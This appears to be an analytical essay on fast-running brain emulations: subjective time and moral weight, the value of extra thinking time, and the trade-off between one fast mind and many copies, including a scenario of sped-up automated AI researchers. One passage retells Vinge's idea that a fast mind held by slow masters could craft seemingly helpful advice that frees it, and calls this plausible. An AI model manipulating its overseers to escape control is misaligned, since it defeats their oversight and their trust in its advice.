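Nobody can speed up a living brain uniformly, but animals might differ in how they experience time. In a 2020 report for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, Jason Schukraft gives a roughly 70 per cent chance that some animals spend at least half of their waking lives at a subjective rate at least twice as fast as others. He estimates that songbirds and honeybees have 2 to 10 times as many subjective moments per second as humans. He thinks the whole range is no more than a factor of 100, with humans near the middle, so an emulation running a thousand times faster than real time would be far outside it.

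Schukraft argues that an animal's subjective rate should multiply the value of its experiences. He reasons that the harm of an electric shock depends on how intense it feels rather than on the voltage, so the harm of a long pain should depend on how long it feels. In *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, Mogensen replies with the example of a hand on a hot stove. How long the hand touches the stove corresponds to the voltage, while how long the burning sensation lasts corresponds to how intense the shock feels, and a clock can measure the length of that sensation. This seems to defeat the analogy as an argument for subjective time, although it doesn't show that clock time is the right measure.

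Much of the evidence about animals comes from critical flicker-fusion frequency, the rate at which a flashing light starts to look steady. Mogensen puts this rate at about 60 flashes per second for humans, 146 for the pied flycatcher (a small bird), and 200 to 350 for honeybees, dragonflies and flies. These tests measure how finely an animal's vision can separate events in time. A fly can see changes that a human could see only in a slow-motion recording.

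They don't show how long a second feels to the fly. The difference between hearing and vision that Lee describes suggests that fine timing and felt duration can vary independently, as does an experiment by Chess Stetson and colleagues that both Lee and Mogensen discuss. Volunteers judged afterwards that their own free fall had lasted much longer than other people's, but while falling they were no better at reading a rapidly alternating display. Schukraft acknowledges that only a handful of studies have tried to measure differences in felt time directly in humans, and none have done so in other animals.

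A flicker test would be even less informative for an emulation. With fast enough cameras, a human emulation running at 1,000 times real time would see a physical light flicker at up to about 60,000 flashes per second. That follows from the speed factor alone, so it would give no new reason to believe that the emulation has a thousand times as much experience.

### More life and more suffering

The choice between subjective and clock time makes a large difference to how much happiness or suffering a fast emulation has.

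| Case | Amount by subjective time | Amount by clock time |
|---|---|---|
| An 80-year life at 1,000 times real time | 80 years | About 29 days |
| One physical year at 1,000 times real time | 1,000 years | 1 year |
| One physical year of one emulation at 10 times real time | 10 years | 1 year |
| One physical year of ten copies at real time | 10 years | 10 years |

An owner with a fixed amount of computing power might run either one emulation at ten times real time or ten copies at real time. Both options create the same amount of happiness if subjective time is the right measure, but the ten copies have ten times as much in total if clock time is. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have argued that digital minds could come to have most of the world's welfare, partly because they could run so fast. Mogensen points out that this argument from speed relies on subjective time being the right measure.

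Speed would still have some value for the emulation herself even if clock time determined how much her feelings counted. Mogensen's argument concerns pleasant and unpleasant feelings, and most theories of a good life include other things. If she had one physical day left before a shutdown, running at 1,000 times real time would give her about 2.7 subjective years, enough to write a book or make up with an estranged friend. Those would be real achievements even if her enjoyment of them counted for only a day.

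Ignoring suffering at high speed because of Mogensen's doubts would also be risky. In *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, he puts the probability that animals differ in their experience of time in a morally relevant way at roughly 10 to 30 per cent, though he calls this estimate unstable. Suppose someone gave subjective time only a 10 per cent chance of being the right measure for emulations. If an ordinary human hour counts as one unit under both possibilities, a clock hour of pain at 1,000 times real time would still count, on average, about 100 times as much as an hour of ordinary pain.

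Mogensen also accepts that a person's thoughts can make pain more intense, for example when she expects it to get worse. An emulation running at that speed would have six weeks to think about her pain between a supervisor's hourly checks.

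## Does more time to think produce better thinking?

More time improves thinking a lot on some problems and hardly at all on others. A uniform speedup doesn't make an emulated person think any better in each subjective hour, so it can improve their work only by giving them more of those hours before the answer is due.

Let q(T) be the chance that she solves a given problem within T hours of her own time. If the answer is due in D physical hours, her chance is q(D) at real time and q(sD) when she runs s times faster. The speedup gives her more time to think but doesn't change the function q. Researchers can therefore study what speed would do for her work by giving ordinary people more or less time, without building an emulation.

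The shape of the curve matters a great deal. Suppose that 40 per cent of the problems in her field are beyond her however long she tries, and that solutions to the rest come to her at random, after 100 hours on average. Then

q(T) = 0.6 × (1 − e^(−T/100))

Suppose an emulated person has a 20 per cent chance of solving a problem in a 40-hour week. Running at ten times real time raises her chance in the same week to 59 per cent. At 1,000 times it is 60 per cent, and more speed doesn't raise it further. Real gains may be larger than in this example, since she could spend some of the extra hours learning things that bring the other 40 per cent within reach.

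### Vinge's dog and Dennett's slow machine

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. At a million times real time, those thousand years would take less than nine hours. He called a human-level mind that only runs faster "weakly superhuman", and he thought "strong superhumanity" would need more than speed. He allowed that a dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it first.

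The dog example is a good argument against treating speed as a general substitute for ability. If a dog faces a page of algebra, q(T) is zero for every T. The argument is weaker for people. Unlike dogs, they can use the time to read, keep notes, and notice that one approach has failed and try another.

Vinge expected much more from a fast human. In the same passage he imagines someone locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. If the prisoner planned for three years, her masters would have about a minute and a half to think. He has little doubt that she could come up with "helpful advice" for them that would incidentally set her free. People sometimes talk their way out of trouble at ordinary speed, so years of preparation would plausibly help.

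The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives speed a larger role. In *Fast Thinking* (1987), he writes that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time to fend for itself is not intelligent in practice, however complex it is. He mentions the suggestion that the brains of patients with Parkinson's disease are terribly slowed but otherwise normal, and points out that the condition is just as crippling even so.

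Dennett's main example is two machines that run the same program, one a million times more slowly than the other. The slow one might be made of beer cans tied together with string. Both compute the same function, but only the fast one can steer a body through the world, and Dennett thinks we could reasonably call it a mind without calling the slow one a mind.

But Dennett says that only relative speed matters. If the important events in the world unfolded a hundred times more slowly, an intelligent creature could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing. He also denies that some critical speed produces a mysterious new effect. We can therefore learn much more from his argument about what a mind loses by falling behind events than about what it gains by getting far ahead of them. A driver who needs twenty seconds to recognise a pedestrian is dangerous, but half a second is fast enough.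 Cutting that to half a millisecond would make her only slightly safer, because her car would still take as long to stop. Once a mind can keep up with events, more speed gives it only extra thought, and the value of that thought depends on the curve.

### Why quick people do better on tests

People with shorter reaction times and quicker brain responses tend to score higher on intelligence tests. *Is general intelligence little more than the speed of higher-order processing?* (Schubert, Hagemann and Frischkorn, 2017) describes the association as moderate. This association does not by itself show that making someone a thousand times quicker would make them a genius.

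The finding compares different people, whose brains differ in many ways besides speed, whereas an emulation run at two different speeds is the same brain both times. To judge whether the finding applies to emulations, we need to know how slowness might damage thinking. The psychologist Timothy Salthouse has proposed two ways it could.

*The Processing-Speed Theory of Adult Age Differences in Cognition* (Salthouse, 1996) attributes older adults' worse performance on tests of memory, reasoning and spatial ability partly to what it calls the limited time mechanism. If the early steps of a task take too long, the person has too little time for the later ones. This matters mainly when there is a deadline or something else to attend to.

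Salthouse calls the other the simultaneity mechanism, and compares it to juggling. Many kinds of thinking require a person to keep several things in mind at once. Someone who works slowly may forget the results of the early steps before finishing the later ones, and then has to repeat the early steps or do without their results. Extra time does not help, because the problem is how fast she processes information relative to how fast she forgets it. Salthouse blames slower processing rather than faster forgetting, since studies suggest that adults of all ages forget at very similar rates.

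A rough formula shows what a uniform speedup would do to each mechanism. Suppose that an intermediate result stays usable for a time f and that each mental step takes a time t. The number of results a person can have available at once is then about

f / t

If a woman's results last ten seconds before she forgets them (f) and each mental step takes two seconds (t), she can work with five results at once. If age slows her steps to two and a half seconds but doesn't change how fast she forgets, she can work with four. If the younger woman is emulated at 1,000 times real time (s), her steps take two milliseconds, but her results also fade after ten milliseconds, so she can still work with five. In general, (f/s)/(t/s) = f/t, so the speed of the emulation doesn't change this number. But the number of steps she can finish before an outside deadline D is sD/t, which grows in proportion to her speed.

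A uniform speedup can almost entirely remove the limited time mechanism, at least where the time limit comes from outside, but it doesn't help with the simultaneity mechanism. Salthouse quotes the psychologist Lemmon, who suggested in 1927 that intelligence might depend on how many of the brain's association centres are active together, and that a person who forms connections quickly activates more of them before the first ones die down. If that is why quick people score well, an emulation running a thousand times faster gains no such advantage, because her first centres would also die down a thousand times sooner.

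Information that goes out of date is an exception. A trader who takes a minute to compare ten share prices has some outdated prices by the end, and Salthouse notes that slow thinkers have this problem as well. At 1,000 times real time, she would finish in 60 milliseconds, with most of the prices still current.

She could also use some of her extra time to make up for a poor memory by writing notes and rereading them. But she would still have to understand the notes with the same mind. If an insight required her to hold seven ideas in mind at once and she could manage only five, more notes might not be enough.

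Salthouse also points out that computers have improved so much partly because programmers wrote new programs to take advantage of faster machines, rather than just running the old ones more quickly. He thinks people may adapt in the opposite direction as they slow down, for instance by relying on solutions they already know. An emulated accountant with a subjective month to prepare for tomorrow's meeting could likewise change her methods, recalculating every figure instead of spot-checking. Her work would be better, although anyone with a free month could do the same.

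### An attempt to make people faster

A correlation can't show whether speed causes high scores, so Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018), in *Faster, but not smarter*, tried to speed people up with nicotine given through the skin. Their conference abstract on the experiment, *Faster equals smarter?*, reports that they tested each of 47 participants with nicotine and with a placebo. The experiment was double-blind, so neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which was being given.

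Nicotine shortened participants' reaction times (p = .026) on a task in which people hold a short list in memory and say whether a new item was on it. It also shortened the delay before the P3, an electrical response in the brain (p = .010). It explained an estimated 8 per cent of the variation in reaction times, 12 per cent of the variation in the delay and 5 per cent of the variation in intelligence test scores, but the effect on test scores was not significant at the usual .05 threshold (p = .078). Schubert and her colleagues concluded that the results contradict theories in which greater speed causes greater intelligence. They suggested that some structural feature of the brain makes people both quick and clever.

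That is a strong conclusion to draw from 47 people and a p-value of .078. The estimated effect on test scores was more than half the size of the effect on reaction times, so a larger study might well find that scores do improve. Nicotine is also an imperfect test of speed, because it may affect the brain in other ways and the speedup it produces is tiny compared with those discussed for emulations.

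For a uniform speedup, it hardly matters who is right. If brain structure explains the correlation, an emulation has the same structure at every speed. If speed itself helps, it probably helps by letting people do more within a test's time limit, or by letting them finish later steps before they lose the results of earlier ones. An emulation gets the first benefit as extra subjective hours, which are already in the formula. She doesn't get the second, because her forgetting speeds up too. An engineer could try to speed up her thinking but not her forgetting, but that would be closer to Vinge's rewired dog, and she might no longer think like the woman she was modelled on.

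### Chess against the clock

Chess is the best place to see what extra thinking time does for people, because the clock records how long they took and a computer can grade the moves. More time clearly helps players choose better moves. *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making* (Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues, 2012) gave players five minutes to think about a position and compared the first move they proposed with their final choice. Stronger players had better first ideas, but in complex positions players at every level tended to improve on theirs. Grandmasters also make more errors and blunders when they have less time than usual, according to earlier work cited in *Response time in rapid chess* (Sigman et al., 2010).

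It is harder to say how much extra thinking time helps. *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) studied blitz tournaments, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game. Blitz results, with less than 5 per cent of the normal time, accounted for up to 81 per cent of the variation in players' overall skill. Most of the difference between good and bad players seems to arise in the first few seconds, when they recognise familiar patterns.

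However, the 81 per cent reflects how strong players are relative to each other, not how well they play. If every player were much weaker at blitz by the same amount, the rankings would be unchanged, and blitz results would predict normal skill perfectly. The figure is therefore compatible with extra time making everyone much better. It does suggest that extra time seldom lets a weak player overtake her rivals if they get it too.

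There is some evidence that strong chess players benefit more from extra time than weak ones. In *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007) found that differences in skill predicted results less well as time limits got tighter, both in games on an online server and in world championship matches. They conclude that slow processes such as searching through possible moves are at least as important for strong players as for weak ones. Many researchers had expected the opposite because they thought experts rely mostly on fast recognition.

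Van Harreveld and colleagues also mention that Garry Kasparov played about 100 rating points worse in simultaneous exhibitions, where he had to divide his attention among several opponents. They doubt that he would have considered the drop slight, as others had, since at the time it would have taken him from first in the world to about tenth. In chess's Elo system, a player with a 100-point advantage can expect to score about 64 per cent. So an unhurried Kasparov would usually have won a long match against a hurried one, but he'd have lost or drawn plenty of the games.

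In the largest datasets, longer thinking goes with worse decisions, but the extra time probably isn't the cause. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) found that decision quality fell by about 0.02 for each extra minute chess players spent on a move. It also found a drop about twice as large between moves 30 and 39, when players are usually short of time because they don't get more until move 40. It would be odd if both more time and less time made people play worse. A better explanation is that players stop to think when a position is difficult, and difficult positions lead to bad moves even after a long think.

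Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, support this explanation with data from more than 12 million online games. To estimate how useful thought would be in each position, they had a chess program choose one move after a shallow search and another after a deep one, and measured how much better the second was. Players took longer where the difference was large, and stronger players matched their time to it more closely. Knowing when it's worth stopping to think seems to be part of being good at chess, so a weaker player with a thousand times as long might waste much of it on moves that need little thought.

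Difficulty also mattered most in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016), which studied chess positions with at most six pieces. Computers have worked out the result of perfect play for all such positions. A move is a blunder if it turns a winning position into a drawn or lost one, or a drawn position into a lost one. The amateur games included 24.6 million positions in which a player could blunder. A position's difficulty predicted blunders much better than either the player's rating or the time left on the clock. Extra time again helped higher-rated players relatively more.

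The amateurs in that dataset had only three minutes each for a whole game, so the result covers differences of seconds. It doesn't show that an extra day would also matter less than difficulty. The positions in the study have few pieces and a definite answer, so a good player with a free day could probably work out many of those she gets wrong in three seconds.

The value of extra time also depends on the kind of problem. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) gave players in three skill groups tactical problems, about the next few moves, and strategic problems, about long-term plans. The less skilled players were more vulnerable in tactics than in strategy, especially under time pressure. That makes sense if tactics depend on calculating variations one after another, which a moderately good player can do given enough time. Judging a long-term plan requires a feeling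 for which positions tend to turn out well, which she can't develop in another ten minutes at the board.

### Reasoning tests and science questions

Testing companies have a practical reason to study the effect of extra time, because some students get it and others don't. In *Impact of Fewer Questions per Section on SAT I Scores*, Bridgeman, Trapani and Curley (2004) removed questions from a 30-minute section of the American college entrance exam during two national sittings. One version of the verbal section had 23 questions instead of 35, which gave students about 50% more time per question. The researchers could then compare answers to the same questions with more and less time.

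The students gained surprisingly little. Verbal scores rose by less than 10 points on a scale from 200 to 800, and mathematics scores by less than 30. High scorers tended to benefit more, and students who scored 400 or below did not benefit.

A fast emulation would have far more than 50% extra time. At 1,000 times real time, a 30-minute section would last her almost three weeks. She could finish every question and check her answers repeatedly, so she would lose no marks by rushing. She might also rediscover geometry she had forgotten. But if she had never met a word in the verbal section, she would be unlikely to work out its meaning, even in three weeks.

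*GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) shows the same thing with much more capable people. The paper presents 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts who had a doctorate in the right field, or were studying for one, answered 65 per cent correctly. Skilled people from other fields managed 34 per cent, although they spent more than half an hour on each question on average and could use the whole web apart from AI assistants. Guessing among the four options would have given them 25 per cent.

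So half an hour of searching raised intelligent, well-educated people's scores by at most about nine percentage points over guessing. The specialists' years of training added another 31 points.

This is some of the best evidence that unhurried thought can't replace knowledge, but the questions are not a fair sample of science. Specialists wrote them to be hard for outsiders with a search engine, so the test includes few of the many questions that half an hour of reading would settle. The study also reports only one overall score for non-experts, so it doesn't show how the same people would have done after five minutes or a week. The experts' own score of 65 per cent rises to 74 per cent without the mistakes they clearly recognised afterwards, some of which they might have caught with more time.

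### Eight hours of research engineering

The results look very different when people have a long task in a field they know. In *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024), 61 human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, such as making a piece of code run faster. The starting solution scored zero and a strong reference solution scored one. Of the attempts, 82 per cent ended above zero, and 24 per cent matched or beat the reference.

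With two hours each, the best AI systems of 2024 scored four times as high as the humans, but with eight hours the humans were narrowly ahead. A system's best score can't fall when it gets more time, so the humans' score must have more than quadrupled when their time quadrupled. Their later hours added more, on average, than their first two, which is the reverse of diminishing returns.

An engineer new to a problem has little to show for the first hour or two, which she spends reading code and finding out why nothing works, but later she can use what she learned. An emulation that could fit in a whole working day before a deadline would therefore have a large advantage over a person with only an hour.

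The study also reports results for a total of 32 hours, but these combine separate eight-hour attempts, so they show the value of having several people try the same problem separately. Nobody in the study worked on a single attempt for longer than a day. Some of the eight hours was also spent waiting for computers to train models, and a faster engineer could not have shortened that wait.

### Where time can stand in for ability

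Extra time seems most useful when a person can think of things to try and can tell whether they worked. The RE-Bench engineers could run their code and see the score. A chess player calculating a tactic can follow each line far enough to see whether it loses a piece. In such cases a less gifted person may reach the same result as a gifted one by trying more options, so speed will compensate for much of the difference in ability if the deadline is in physical time.

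A non-expert with a GPQA question about a chemical reaction is in a much worse position. She can find ten web pages about the reaction, but she may not know which of them applies, and she gets no signal when she has picked the wrong option. If she spends more hours searching in the same way, she finds more pages that she can't judge.

Even where extra time helps, it tends to help able people more. The high scorers on the college entrance exam gained more than the low scorers, stronger chess players gained relatively more than weaker ones, and van Harreveld and colleagues found that long games separate players more clearly than short ones. Moxley and colleagues, however, saw improvement at all levels. Still, an owner deciding which emulation to speed up has reason to start with one that is already good at the job, because an extra subjective hour costs about the same for any emulation, at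 least at speeds where cost is proportional to speed.

More time to think might also help in ways that none of these tests measure. A mathematician may abandon a promising approach because she has a lecture to prepare, and a judge may skim a file because there are forty more. Russek and colleagues treat thinking as something people ration by weighing its benefits against its drawbacks. If speed let people think for an hour with less risk of missing deadlines, they would ration thought less strictly and explore possibilities that aren't currently worth the time, which could improve their work even if their minds were no better.

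### Can months of study turn a non-expert into an expert?

The obvious reply to the GPQA result is that a fast emulation could spend her extra time getting a degree instead of searching the web. As far as anyone knows, the skilled non-experts were no less intelligent than the experts, and many of them were experts in something else. A physicist who scores 34 per cent on chemistry questions could study chemistry for five subjective years, which would take under two days at 1,000 times real time, and then try again.

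I think this reply is largely right, and the GPQA figures themselves support it.

The gap between 34 and 65 per cent shows roughly how much a specialist's education helps on such questions, though some of it may reflect differences in aptitude between people who choose different sciences. The gap is far larger than any gain from half an hour of careful thought.

The experiments on thinking time therefore cover only the very beginning of what a fast emulation could do.

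| Thinking time | Physical time at 1,000 times real time |
|---|---|
| Five minutes on a chess position | 0.3 seconds |
| Half an hour on a GPQA question | 1.8 seconds |
| Eight hours on a RE-Bench task | 29 seconds |
| A five-year doctorate | 1.8 days |

The experiments are a fair guide to how much better the fast emulation's answer would be when someone needs it within half a minute. But if the answer can wait until the end of the week, her advantage depends mainly on how well she learns, which none of these studies lasted long enough to measure.

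Study has limits too. To learn chemistry in two days, she would need textbooks and a teacher who could answer questions at her speed, and she would have to do without most laboratory work, because chemicals would still react at the usual rate. Chess would be easier to study, since a program could play against her as fast as she liked. But practice doesn't take everyone equally far. Anderson and colleagues put most amateur players between 1,000 and 2,000 rating points and the world's best above 2,500. Many of those amateurs have been playing for decades, and nobody knows how many would reach 2,500 with another hundred years of practice.

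## When is one fast mind worth more than many at ordinary speed?

One fast mind is worth more than many slower ones when each step of the work depends on the step before, or when the parts have to fit together closely. Many slower copies are worth more when the work has to happen in many places, or when much of it consists of waiting. If the computing power an emulation needs is proportional to its speed, one emulation at 1,000 times real time and 1,000 copies at real time can do the same amount of thinking on the same processors, although the copies need 1,000 times as much memory.

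### Work that has to happen in order

Suppose a software project takes 10,000 hours of work, and the longest chain of tasks that must be done in order takes 2,000 hours. A thousand copies of a programmer running at real time would need at least 2,000 hours, since extra workers can't shorten the chain. One copy running at 1,000 times real time could do all the work in 10 hours.

In general, if the total work is W and the longest chain is C, the physical time needed is

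N copies at real time: at least W/N or C, whichever is longer

one mind at speed factor s: W/s

A mind running s times faster than real time never finishes later than s copies at ordinary speed, provided she doesn't have to wait for anything and can do each task as well as they can. She can do all their tasks one after another in the same time, and she finishes sooner when each step depends on the one before, because the copies can't work on those steps simultaneously.

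Copies also have to explain things to each other. A programmer who works alone knows why she rejected the obvious file format in the second week, but in a team someone has to write the reason down and someone else has to read it. A thousand people make 499,500 pairs, and although most pairs never need to talk, it is hard to know in advance which ones will. Speed also means that colleagues spend less time waiting for an answer. If forty people need a designer to settle a question that takes an hour's thought, running her at 1,000 times real time cuts their wait to 3.6 seconds.

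When two tasks affect each other, Hanson sees a trade-off between hiring two emulations who talk periodically and hiring one who runs twice as fast and does both. The single emulation avoids the conversations but is probably less suited to one of the tasks and loses time switching between them. Hanson therefore expects fast emulations to coordinate more tasks and slow ones to do fewer tasks better. He thinks very fast individuals or small teams might spend their whole subjective lives on a single software system. At 1,000 times real time, a forty-year career would take about 15 days.

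A project could also combine the two options. Hanson (2014), in *Em Software Engineering Bleg*, asked programmers how their work would change if ems did it. He suggested that an engineer could sketch a design and then split into temporary copies, who would each write one part and negotiate with the others about how the parts connect. The copies would all remember the design, so nobody would have to explain it. Their knowledge of the project would start to diverge as soon as each made decisions that the others hadn't seen. A firm could also save a copy of the engineer who wrote a piece of code and wake her when someone had a question about it.

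A single fast mind also ages quickly. Hanson expects that within a few subjective centuries, ems will become too inflexible to compete. An em running at 1,000 times real time ages a thousand years in one physical year, while a thousand copies working at ordinary speed each age only one. If the fast em had to retire after 200 subjective years, she would last 73 physical days, and a successor would then have to learn the project from her.

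### Fast managers

Hanson expects managers to run faster than the people they manage, because so much of their work is coordination. In one of his examples, a firm has 256 workers and every boss oversees four people, so it needs 64 line bosses, 16 bosses above them, four vice-presidents and a chief executive. Managers make up a quarter of the staff, and a message from a worker to the top passes through three people on the way.

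Hanson would replace the top 21 managers with one em running at 21 times the others' speed. The firm would pay for the same amount of senior management time, but all 64 line bosses would report directly to her, and a worker's message would pass through only a line boss before reaching her. If she divided her time equally, she would have about 20 subjective minutes per physical hour for each line boss, compared with the 15 that a boss in the old pyramid had for each of four subordinates. The line bosses would move temporarily to faster hardware to meet her. A meeting lasting one subjective hour would then take under three minutes of physical time, and each person's subjective hour would cost about the same as usual.

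Whether a fast boss could oversee more people depends on why managers can't do so today. IZA World of Labor's *Can firms oversee more workers with fewer managers?* reports that managers are supervising increasing numbers of workers, but that some firms have held back because they see limits to how far one manager's ability can stretch. It concludes that no universal rule applies. Extra speed solves the problem if managers run out of hours, but it helps less if they lose track of who is doing what, because the fast boss has more time to read her notes on 64 teams but can't keep more of them in mind at once.

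Hanson also expects employers to speed up the ems who negotiate or argue for them, since a faster em can out-think the other side. He describes these gains as private. If two firms in a dispute both run their lawyers ten times faster, each pays for ten times as much legal thought, and neither is necessarily better off. An owner may therefore have good reason to buy speed even where it adds little to economic output.

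### Resting at high speed

Hanson thinks ems might work 12 hours per subjective day and usually run faster at leisure than at work. An em monitoring a power station at real time could take her 12 subjective hours of rest at 1,000 times real time and return to work after about 43 seconds.

An emulated employee who worked at ordinary speed and rested on much faster hardware would work for almost 24 hours in a physical day and live through almost 48. Two copies working alternate 12-hour shifts would also live through 48 hours in total, so they would cost about the same to run. But the copies would have to brief each other twice a day, and one might forget to mention a sticking valve. About 1,000 employees could take turns resting on the fast hardware, so it wouldn't sit idle while any one of them worked.

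### What copies do better

Hanson nevertheless expects temporary copies, which he calls "spurs", to do most of the work. An em makes a spur at the start of a working day, and the spur retires or ends when the day is over. Since employers don't have to pay for a spur's sleep and leisure, spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, but the original em learns nothing from what her spurs do.

If rest counts toward running time, equal running time no longer means equal work. In an hour, a thousand rested spurs do 1,000 hours of work, while an em who runs a thousand times as fast but spends half her life resting does only 500. She could use spurs of her own, but she wouldn't keep their memories of the day, which would be a serious loss on a long project that depended on one person understanding everything.

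Copies are also better at being in several places at once. If 1,000 patients each need ten minutes with a doctor at the same time, a thousand copies can take one patient each. A single doctor running at 1,000 times real time has the same total attention to give, but she would experience the ten minutes as a week of listening to 1,000 people speak extremely slowly. She would have to keep switching between them, and a human doctor would probably do this badly.

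When a search requires only thought, one fast mind can finish it as quickly as many minds at ordinary speed. Suppose there are 100,000 candidate molecules to consider on paper. In the time a thousand copies of a chemist take to consider 100 each, one chemist running a thousand times faster can consider all 100,000. She can also drop a whole family of molecules after the first few look hopeless, which the copies can do only if they keep each other informed. The copies have an advantage if each molecule needs a person at a laboratory bench for a day.

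Another possible benefit of having many people is that their mistakes can cancel out. If N people estimate the same quantity, each with a typical error σ, and their errors have correlation ρ, the typical error of their average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

If 1,000 people make estimates with unrelated errors, the average of their estimates is off by about 3 per cent of σ, the typical size of one person's error. With a correlation of 0.5, it is off by 71 per cent of σ, and adding more people barely helps. Copies of one em share the same education and blind spots, including any wrong formula the original learned at university, so their errors are probably strongly correlated.

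An owner who wants variety should therefore use different people, but they don't have to run slowly. A machine that can run one mind at 1,000 times real time can run 1,000 different minds in turn, giving each a subjective hour, and finish in a physical hour. A thousand machines, each running one mind at real time, would also take an hour. On the fast machine, later minds could read what earlier ones wrote, or the owner could hide the answers if she wanted independent opinions.

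### How much extra researchers add

Economists who study growth often describe research with a formula in which output rises less than proportionally with the number of researchers. A simple version that includes speed is

research output = s × N^λ

where s is the researchers' speed factor, N is their number and λ (lambda) is usually below 1. The exponent is below 1 partly because researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers raises output by 62 per cent. If it is 0.4, doubling raises output by only 32 per cent. Speed has no such exponent, because a researcher who runs twice as fast does everything she would have done anyway in half the time.

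The table shows how much research different teams would do with the same total amount of thinking, compared with one researcher working in real time. The last two columns assume that the researcher originally spent 1 per cent of their working time waiting for things that don't speed up.

| Team | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.4, with waiting | λ = 0.7, with waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mind at 1,000 times real time | 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 91 |
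| 10 minds at 100 times | 251 | 501 | 126 | 252 |
| 100 minds at 10 times | 63 | 251 | 58 | 230 |
| 1,000 minds at real time | 16 | 126 | 16 | 126 |

If there is no waiting, one fast researcher does 63 times as much as 1,000 copies when λ is 0.4, and about eight times as much when it is 0.7. Matching her would take about 32 million copies when λ is 0.4 and 19,000 when it is 0.7. These results are not evidence that speed really is better, because the formula that produces them favours speed whenever λ is below 1.

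A little waiting changes the result a lot. If λ is 0.7, the fast researcher falls behind the 1,000 copies once waiting takes up about 0.7 per cent of the original job, or a little over three minutes in an eight-hour day. If λ is 0.4, she stays ahead until waiting takes up about half an hour of that day. In both columns with waiting, ten minds at 100 times real time do best of the four teams. An owner with a thousandfold budget would therefore usually do better to split it between speed and copies than to spend it all on either.

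There is little evidence for any particular exponent. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland assume 0.7 when an AI company's research staff grows from 800 to 4,000 and 0.3 when it grows from 4,000 to 200,000. They chose these values to account for wasted effort in large organisations, not by fitting them to data. A falling exponent seems reasonable, because the second researcher on a problem probably adds more than the two-hundred-thousandth.

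Historical data can't easily settle the matter, because research also gets harder as people make the easier discoveries. Growth models often capture this with a second exponent, β, and write the growth rate of technology as proportional to N^λ / A^β, where A is the level of technology. If technology grows at a steady rate, the extra researchers must exactly offset the extra difficulty, so

λ × (growth rate of N) = β × (growth rate of A)

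If the number of researchers grows by 4 per cent a year and technology by 1 per cent, β must be four times λ. A λ of 0.4 with a β of 1.6 fits, and so does a λ of 0.7 with a β of 2.8, so the growth rates alone don't determine either value. Even a good estimate for human researchers might not apply to copies of one em, who would understand each other easily but would also tend to have the same ideas.

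### Three imaginary companies

In a 2025 post, Greenblatt and Lifland consider a similar question about speed and numbers for automated AI researchers rather than emulations. They compare three companies with the same total computing power for experiments.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available to staff | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
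| Quality of staff | Median at today's leading AI companies | Typical of such a company after rapid hiring | World's 100 best |
| H100 processors | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

The table measures time as the staff experience it. AutomatedCorp represents a company whose researchers think 50 times faster than people, so one physical year gives them 50 years of work. Its processors look scarce because one year's computing has to last the staff 50 years of their own time. Part of the 50-fold speedup comes from working around the clock, which the post counts as a factor of three.

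Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's week of work. He argues that the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp, which is similar in size, should also speed up progress at least tenfold, and his best guess is twentyfold. Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would be badly handicapped but that AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain the difference. He adds that aliens who were 50 times slower than humans, and only as good at research as SlowCorp's staff, would see NormalCorp much as we see AutomatedCorp. Unless we have evidence that returns to labour fall off at exactly our own speed, we should expect gains from AutomatedCorp similar to those the aliens would expect from NormalCorp.

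With the post's exponent of 0.3, 50 times as many staff multiplies research labour by only 3.2, while the speedup multiplies it by 50, so nearly all the extra labour comes from speed. Together they multiply research labour by about 160, before counting the gain from better staff. Guessing that progress would be twenty times faster already assumes that the fixed supply of computing holds the company back a great deal.

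The post lists several reasons why the two steps might not be symmetrical. SlowCorp may be unusually bad because people need time to get started, and a week leaves them little time to get anything done. Losing the few best researchers may also hurt more than gaining thousands of others like them helps. And if a company already has a sensible balance of staff and computing, a large cut in staff alone could hurt a lot, while a large increase could help only a little. Similarly, a farmer would lose most of her wheat with a hundredth of the usual water but would hardly grow more with a hundred times as much.

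Greenblatt doubts that this last problem is serious, because the computing available to AI researchers has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without making either labour or computing useless. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a shortage of computing as the best objection to the idea that AI research could keep accelerating without more hardware. One commenter on Greenblatt's post objects that the important quantity is the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models, which has not grown with total computing because the largest models have grown too. Someone replied that the fast researchers could work on smaller models and run many more experiments. The commenter answered that some discoveries may be impossible at small scale, and asked whether anyone could have developed reasoning models by experimenting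 only on systems the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

Another critic objects that SlowCorp has 625,000 processors per researcher but uses methods from a world where researchers have far fewer. If the whole field had developed with such short deadlines and so much computing, the critic argues, it would have automated much more of its work, and SlowCorp would do less badly. That seems right, and it makes the tenfold figure less convincing as a guide to AutomatedCorp, whose staff would have 50 years to adapt their methods.

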